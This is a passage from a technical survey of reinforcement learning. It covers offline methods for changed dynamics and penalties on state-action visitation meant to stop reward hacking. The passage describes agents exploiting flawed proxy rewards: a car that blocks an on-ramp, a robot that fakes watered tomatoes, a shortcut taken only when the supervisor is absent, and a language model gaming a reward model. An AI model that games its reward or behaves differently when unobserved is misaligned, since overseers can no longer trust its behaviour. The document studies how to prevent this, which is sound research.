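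In practice, ASOR labels a state as good only if its estimated value and estimated visitation count are both high. The count is a proxy for accessibility, and in small simulators ASOR estimates the count from how closely several learned models agree about the next state. The count can be misleading if one environment supplies most of the data, because that environment's states will look common even if they are inaccessible in other environments.

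In the lava grid, adding ASOR to PPO greatly improved performance, while adding SRPO helped only a little. PPO and SRPO did especially badly when the movable block was in row 5, because they treated two cells in that row as good.

Xue and colleagues also trained agents on ten maps of an obstacle-course game, where trampolines, conveyor belts and hammers behaved differently on each map. PPO succeeded in 36.1% of runs, SRPO in 37.6% and ASOR in 38.7%, with standard deviations of at most 0.9 points. The rate of unnecessary jumps was 6.4% for PPO and 2.9% for ASOR. ASOR had a higher total reward (0.55) than PPO (0.33) and SRPO (0.34), but all three standard deviations were at least 0.25.

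### Changes in mass, shape, joints and friction

The ASOR experiments include an offline comparison that uses training data from the original robots, robots with three times the body mass, and robots in a medium ten times as dense. The table reports averages over four datasets per robot.

| Robot | MAPLE | MAPLE with DARA | MAPLE with SRPO | MAPLE with ASOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 22.5 | 26.3 | 22.3 | 28.5 |
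| Hopper | 37.5 | 40.5 | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 46.5 | 44.3 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| Average | 35.5 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 45.3 |

SRPO beats DARA by more than the spread over seeds on five of the twelve datasets, and DARA beats SRPO by that much on one. On the other six, their ranges of one standard deviation overlap or touch. When ASOR ignored visitation counts, its average fell to 39, about the same as SRPO's, which suggests that the accessibility filter accounts for most of ASOR's advantage over SRPO. But the scores combine changes in mass and density, so they do not show how the methods handle changes in mass alone. Learning from several environments at once also suits SRPO and ASOR better than DARA, which needs a particular target environment.

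*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Long, 2026) compares methods in a setting closer to DARA's intended use. Each method had a million source transitions and only 5,000 from a single target environment. Some changes altered the body's shape, such as a larger head for Hopper or smaller front legs for Ant, while others greatly reduced the range of motion of selected joints. The table gives means and spreads over five seeds, with IQL trained on the combined data as a baseline.

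| Change | Robot | IQL | DARA | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | HalfCheetah | 30.0 ± 1.6 | 26.6 ± 3.3 | 41.3 ± 0.4 |
| Shape | Hopper | 13.5 ± 0.2 | 13.5 ± 0.4 | 13.4 ± 0.1 |
| Shape | Walker2d | 23.0 ± 4.7 | 23.3 ± 3.3 | 24.7 ± 1.7 |
| Shape | Ant | 38.7 ± 3.8 | 41.3 ± 1.8 | 40.6 ± 2.1 |
| Joint limits | HalfCheetah | 12.3 ± 1.2 | 10.6 ± 1.2 | 16.8 ± 4.2 |
| Joint limits | Hopper | 58.7 ± 8.4 | 43.9 ± 15.2 | 65.4 ± 1.5 |
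| Joint limits | Walker2d | 34.3 ± 9.8 | 35.2 ± 22.5 | 39.0 ± 6.7 |
| Joint limits | Ant | 50.0 ± 5.6 | 42.3 ± 7.6 | 50.5 ± 6.7 |
| Friction | HalfCheetah | 45.0 ± 6.8 | 40.1 ± 7.9 | 5.1 ± 2.0 |
| Friction | Hopper | 7.9 ± 0.0 | 7.9 ± 0.1 | 7.8 ± 0.3 |
| Friction | Walker2d | 5.4 ± 0.0 | 5.4 ± 0.3 | 4.9 ± 0.7 |
| Friction | Ant | 7.8 ± 0.3 | 7.8 ± 0.1 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |

With joint limits, SRPO has the higher mean on all four robots, but the ranges overlap on Walker2d and Ant. With changes in shape, SRPO is clearly better on HalfCheetah, and the other three robots show no clear difference. With friction, DARA is far ahead on HalfCheetah, SRPO is slightly ahead on Ant, and the other two robots show no clear difference.

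SRPO's assumption does not predict these results. A joint limit violates the assumption by making some poses unreachable, yet SRPO does relatively well there. It does worst when friction changes, even though that change does not directly rule out any pose.

The ranking reverses when a simulated hand has to turn a pen or open a door. Over eight tasks with restricted joints or shortened fingers, DARA scores a total of 251.8 and SRPO 51.4. DARA is clearly ahead on six tasks, and the ranges overlap on the other two. On all four door tasks, SRPO scores below 2, while DARA scores between 20 and 58. Sparse rewards may be part of the reason, because SRPO relies on value estimates to identify good states. Joint limits favour SRPO in locomotion but DARA in manipulation, so the type of change alone does not determine which method is better.

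Neither method reliably improves on pooling the data. IQL totals 326.6 on the locomotion tasks, compared with 321.2 for SRPO and 297.9 for DARA, and it also beats both on the hand tasks. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports the same for DARA on 32 tasks with altered gravity or friction, where DARA averaged 27.7 and IQL 28.0. The paper's own method averaged 37.7, so DARA's weak results do not apply to all methods that compare transitions. It groups transitions with similar next states, estimates the change in dynamics within each group, and discards more source data from groups with large changes.

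Liu and Long's method, TABB, weights source transitions by how much the change in dynamics affects their value. It compares the recorded value target, $r+\gamma V(s')$, with the one predicted by a model of the target environment for the same state and action. For "stay" on the slippery floor, with $V$ taken from a policy that always stays, the difference is $0.99\times0.02\times34\approx0.67$, while DARC's one-step penalty is 0.02. TABB's total score is 584.2 on the locomotion tasks and 453.4 on the hand tasks. Liu and Long did not test ASOR, so their results do not show how the improved state constraint compares with the newer transition methods.

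### Changes in obstacles

The evidence on obstacles comes from separate experiments. The lava grid experiment compared ASOR and SRPO with standard and imitation methods, but not with DARA or other transition methods. Xia and colleagues' method had the highest total score across six altered maze layouts, but they did not compare it with a state-only method.

A new wall makes some one-step moves impossible, which violates SRPO's assumption. Xue, Cai and colleagues name mazes with different layouts as a failure case. A transition method can penalise or discard recorded moves through the wall if the wall shows up in the target data. ASOR can exclude areas that the wall closes off completely. But if the wall only forces a detour, every state may remain accessible, and ASOR has to rely on estimated values to determine whether the old route is still worth following.

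## Visitation constraints when the reward is wrong

An agent can know its environment well and still fail because its reward is wrong. In one traffic simulator, a program controls a few cars among human drivers, and its proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Laidlaw and colleagues found that optimising this reward led one of the controlled cars to stop on a highway on-ramp and never move again. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrived. Human drivers rarely stop like this, so a penalty for straying from their visitation distribution would discourage it.

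### A penalty as a guard against reward errors

Let $\beta$ now stand for the base policy, and suppose the proxy reward $\tilde r(s,a)$ overstates the true reward by an unknown amount $\Delta(s,a)$. A policy's true average reward is then $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde r-\Delta]$. For any $\Delta$ and any penalty strength $\alpha$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{e^{\Delta/\alpha}\mu_\beta}{\mu_\pi}\Big]\le\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\big[e^{\Delta/\alpha}\big].$$

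If $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}[e^{\Delta/\alpha}]\le1$, the right side is at most zero, so the overstatement costs the policy at most $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)$. The error $\Delta=\alpha\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_\beta)$ meets this condition and costs exactly that much. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)=\min_{\Delta:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}[e^{\Delta/\alpha}]\le1}\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde r-\Delta].$$

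Maximising the penalised reward is the same as maximising the true reward against an adversary who picks the worst error within a budget. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves such a duality for general convex penalties on state-action visitation, and shows that the policy that maximises the penalised objective is optimal for the worst-case reward.

The budget allows large errors only in regions the base policy rarely visits. With $\alpha=1$, it rules out a proxy that overstates the reward by 4 in a region that makes up 10% of the base policy's visitation. If the region makes up 0.01%, the budget allows the same overstatement as long as the proxy understates the reward by about 0.005 elsewhere.

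The penalised variables determine which errors the penalty covers. Repeating the derivation with $d$ in place of $\mu$ gives errors $\Delta(s)$ that depend only on the state, and using $\rho$ gives errors $\Delta(s,a,s')$. A state penalty cannot protect against a proxy that wrongly favours one direction around the ring, because the clockwise and counterclockwise agents have the same state visitation. If the dynamics are unchanged, a state-action penalty equals the transition penalty, so it also covers errors that depend on the next state.

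Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the budgets for KL and a wider family of divergences. For a KL penalty on actions, the budget applies separately in every state:

$$\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\alpha}\le1.$$

Any error that overstates the reward for every action in a state by the same amount exceeds this budget, however small the error is. In the two-state example, the worst case for the action penalty overstates the reward for leaving $S$ by $3.9\alpha$ but leaves the reward in $B$ correct. The worst case for the state-action penalty overstates the reward in $B$ by $2.2\alpha$ at every step. An action penalty therefore does not guard against a proxy that overstates the reward in $B$.

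*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts from a set of possible reward errors and derives a policy penalty from it. In a small experiment, Husain and colleagues raised the low rewards in two simulated tasks, trained policies on the altered rewards and tested them on the original ones. Increasing a bonus for random actions, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, improved the results up to a point and then made them worse.

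These guarantees have a practical weakness: an engineer who doesn't know the true reward cannot check whether the error is within the budget.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an assumption that is easier to judge. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in familiar situations. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is correlated with the true reward if

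$$c=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}[\tilde Z Z]>0.$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount where the base policy never goes. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's data is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

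To get a guarantee from the correlation, consider the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, $\tilde Z-cZ$. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance $1-c^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much its average can rise when the policy changes, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]\ \ge\ \frac1c\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)}\Big).$$

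The left side is the true improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations. If the right side is positive, the policy is not reward hacking. By the duality, a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ guards against every error with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\lambda$ under the base policy. The bound requires the policy to visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. If both rewards depend only on the state, the same bound holds for state visitation.

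The bound requires a large improvement in the proxy. The same inequality shows that the proxy can improve by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and a policy must achieve more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 44% when the correlation $c$ is 0.9, 87% when it is 0.5 and 95% when it is 0.3.

Taking a smaller step does not change the sign of the bound, because mixing a share $t$ of the new policy's visitation into the base policy's multiplies both the proxy gain and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ by $t$. In the trust-region argument, by contrast, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but no policy makes the bound positive.

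### ORPO

Multiplying the bound by constants turns it into an objective: maximise the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)}$, with $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), runs both policies in each iteration and trains a classifier to estimate the density ratio $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_\beta$. PPO then trains the policy on the adjusted reward

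$$\tilde r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,w(s,a),$$

which follows from differentiating the penalty with respect to $\mu_\pi$. In the two-state example, the version that compares only states deducts $3.6\lambda$ in $B$ and $0.07\lambda$ in $S$. Since $w$ can become extremely large, ORPO clips the deduction and ignores the most extreme 1% of values at each end when it estimates $\chi^2$.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on traffic control and three other simulated tasks. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits the political damage they cause. In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin and the proxy rewards spending less on it. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.

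The table gives the median true reward and standard deviation over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
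| Chi-squared, state-action pairs | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| KL, states | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| KL, state-action pairs | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
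| Training on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

State-action penalties outperformed action penalties in all four tasks, with either divergence. In the glucose task, the chi-squared state-action penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The action penalties prevented the worst reward hacking in this task but did slightly worse than the base policy.

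State penalties were less consistent. They did best in the pandemic task, perhaps because they leave the policy freer to change its actions. In traffic, the chi-squared state penalty did worst of all the penalties and barely improved on the base policy. With the next weaker weight, its median was −42, so no tested weight both prevented hacking and allowed much improvement. The KL state penalty had a good median in traffic, but its large standard deviation shows that it did not reliably prevent hacking.

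These scores depend on choosing the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not do in practice. The best weight for the chi-squared state-action penalty was $0.2\sigma$ in three tasks and $0.02\sigma$ in the pandemic task. The theorem prescribes $0.2\sigma$ when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.98. If the correlations were lower than that, the best penalties were too weak for the guarantee to apply.

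Too strong a penalty also hurt performance. In the glucose task, a weight of $\sigma$ gave a score of −113, well below the base policy's −73. This could not happen with exact estimates, because the guarantee holds at that weight for any positive correlation and the base policy is always available. The likely cause is error in the estimated density ratio or in the optimisation.

### Why one action penalty cannot fit every horizon

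Laidlaw and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for action penalties. The penalty is $g(D)$, where $D$ is the average action divergence over the new policy's discounted visits. For any correlation $c$ between 0 and 1, any f-divergence with a continuous $f$, and any strictly increasing function $g$ with $g(0)=0$, there is an environment and a proxy with correlation $c$ for which some policy beats the base policy on the penalised objective but earns lower true reward.

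The construction resembles the two-state example. In state $X$, the agent can stay or move to an absorbing state $Y$. The true reward is $1$ in $X$ and $-1$ in $Y$, and the proxy reward swaps these values. Two other states, where the rewards agree, set the overall correlation between the two rewards to $c$. The base policy leaves $X$ with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the new policy leaves with probability $2(1-\gamma)$.

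As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the difference between the policies' actions shrinks to zero, but the new policy still spends about a third more of its discounted time in $Y$. Its proxy reward rises by at least $(1-c)/8$ per discounted step, and its true reward falls by the same amount. The policy that maximises the penalised objective also hacks the reward, because in this environment the proxy can rise only if the true reward falls.

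This is compatible with the trust-region result that a limit on actions also limits state visitation, because that result applies to a given environment. In the impossibility result, the penalty is fixed first, and the environment can then have a discount factor close enough to 1 to make that penalty too weak. If the penalty is a weight times total variation, the weight must be at least $2\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ to make the new policy unattractive, which is 9.5 at $\gamma=0.9$, 99.5 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 999.5 at $\gamma=0.999$.

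A designer who knows $\gamma$ can choose the weight based on it. If the proxy is never wrong by more than $\Delta_{\max}$, the horizon bound implies that a weight of $2\Delta_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ prevents hacking. The theorem therefore rules out a single action penalty that works for all horizons, but not one tuned to a known horizon. However, such a large weight also blocks many useful changes.

The visitation penalty does not need this adjustment. In the same environment with $\gamma$ close to 1, the chi-squared penalty from the correlation bound is at least $0.24(1-c)$ and the proxy gain is about $0.17(1-c)$, so the objective rejects the new policy for every correlation.

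### KL or chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared to KL because it penalises very unusual behaviour more heavily. In their experiments, chi-squared was better than KL for state-action penalties in all four tasks, but by a large margin only in the tomato task. KL was better for state penalties in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

In PPO-DICE, by contrast, KL worked better than chi-squared. Both findings can be right because the penalties serve different purposes. PPO-DICE compares each policy with the previous one, so density ratios stay near 1 and the main concern is a stable gradient. ORPO compares every policy with a fixed base policy, and the harmful behaviour occurs where the ratios are extreme. ORPO also uses the square root of chi-squared and clips large values, which makes training steadier.

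### Optimising for the worst true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is valid but not the tightest possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for the worst true reward among all those with a given correlation. The result follows from splitting the true reward into two parts:

$$Z=c\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,W,$$

where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. Let $g=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]$ be the proxy gain. The worst possible $W$ lowers the policy's average by as much as the rest of the visitation gap allows, so the guaranteed improvement is

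$$c\,g-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)-g^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a chi-squared divergence of 6.79 and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 1.07, compared with 0.96 from the earlier bound. Both bounds are positive exactly when $g>\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$. The new objective therefore does not show more policies to be safe, but it can rank the safe ones differently.

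Liu and colleagues trained policies on this objective in the same five kinds of environment, including a language model. These policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, as expected from a method that optimises worst-case return, and their true rewards were competitive. Liu and colleagues also tested fixed policies on the traffic and pandemic tasks, scoring them on 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations. Their main method had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations.

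They also found that the original ORPO trained its classifier for too few steps. The classifier therefore underestimated large density ratios, and the policy still visited pairs that the base policy never visited. Training the same classifier for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns, so part of the gain over the original ORPO comes from better estimation. They excluded runs that reached uncovered pairs from the evaluation and reported their frequency separately, because the worst-case reward for those pairs has no lower limit.

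Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues, they chose the correlation setting without using the true reward. They searched for the setting with the best worst-case return and got values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, which are not estimates of the actual correlation.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The worst-case weights show which features a policy could exploit. This variant did best when the assumed features were right, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

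### Language models

For a chatbot that writes a single reply, action and visitation penalties are the same. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action, so the policy does not affect which states occur. The density ratio for a prompt and reply is therefore the ratio of the reply's probabilities under the two policies, and every f-divergence is the same over state-action pairs as over actions.

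Treating each token as an action gives the same result for KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies' state-action visitations equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between their action distributions if the environment is deterministic and each state can be reached by only one sequence of actions, as in text generation. This does not hold for chi-squared divergence, which multiplies across tokens instead of adding.

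Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL divergence penalties on a language model without training a classifier. They used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best penalty weights, the median true reward was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. When another model compared the replies with the base policy's, the chi-squared policies won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. The KL policies had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one run showed clear reward hacking and won only 12%.

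Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to give different results once language models train on long conversations or use tools, but their experiments cover only single replies. The *GUI-Libra* experiments with phone agents penalised only actions, so they don't compare the two approaches.

If the state is the full transcript, the discounted sum of action KLs equals the visitation KL even when users or tools reply randomly, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the density ratio. The two can differ if the state describes only the current situation, such as the files on a computer, because many transcripts can lead to the same files. Merging those transcripts cannot increase the divergence, so the discounted sum of action KLs is an upper bound on the visitation KL.

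An action penalty that uses this sum is thus stricter than a visitation penalty. It penalizes an agent for rewording its messages even if the resulting files are the same. A penalty that uses the average per step can be much too weak. In the two-state example, the average is 0.025 and the sum is 2.5, while the state-action KL is 1.59.

### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, raise the more basic objection that a penalty strong enough to stop hacking may also stop real improvement. They compare three policies. The reference policy $F$ was trained in a version of the environment with no opportunity to hack. The hacking policy $H$ and the oracle policy $O$ were both trained in the full environment, $H$ on the proxy reward and $O$ on the true reward.

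Let $J$ be each policy's return under the proxy and $D$ its divergence from the reference. A weight $\lambda$ selects the oracle only if $J_O-\lambda D_O$ exceeds both $J_F$ and $J_H-\lambda D_H$. When the hacking policy earns more proxy reward and lies further from the reference than the oracle, such a weight exists exactly if

$$\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}>\frac{J_H-J_F}{D_H}.$$

The oracle must gain more proxy reward per unit of divergence from the reference than the hacking policy does. If the hacking policy gains nine times as much proxy reward as the oracle, its divergence must be more than nine times as large.

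This condition gives another reason to prefer chi-squared over KL. Suppose the oracle spends all its time in a region with 10% of the reference policy's visitation, and the hacking policy spends all its time in one with 0.01%. The hacking policy is 33 times as far from the reference policy as the oracle is by the square root of chi-squared, but only 4 times as far by KL.

Opryshko and colleagues checked whether a suitable weight existed in four gridworlds. In Box Moving, a button repeatedly gives a false bonus. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. In the tomato task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and in Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable. To get policies with some randomness, they either applied a softmax to the Q-values or had the agent take a random action 5% of the time. The table shows the share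 of ten training runs in which the oracle ranked first under at least one weight.

| Environment | Softmax, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Softmax, KL | 5% random, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 5% random, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable weight existed in only 26% of cases. The two ways of adding randomness gave very different results, which shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the policies behave in rare situations. A designer would also need to find the weight without knowing the true reward.

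The test ranks three fixed policies and doesn't train ORPO. A penalised learner could find a fourth policy that improves on the reference without matching the oracle, and Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees no more than that. In their tomato experiment, ORPO improved greatly on a base policy that had been trained on the true reward and then took random actions 10% of the time. That base policy was already close to a good one, which makes $D_O$ small and a suitable weight more likely to exist. Visitation penalties are therefore best suited to refining a competent base policy, and they can fail when the best behaviour differs greatly from it.

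Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the training data instead. When a new transition has a surprising reward, their method, MCVL, trains one copy of the agent with that transition and one without it. It then scores both copies with the agent's current reward model and Q-function, and discards the transition if learning from it lowers the score. MCVL performed nearly as well as the oracle in the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

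MCVL needs initial data free of reward hacking, though not a safe reference policy. Without pretraining on such data, it did no better than an unprotected learner in Box Moving. In the tomato task, it also needed a model of which tomatoes were actually watered. Freezing the reward model after pretraining matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection therefore comes from the clean initial data.
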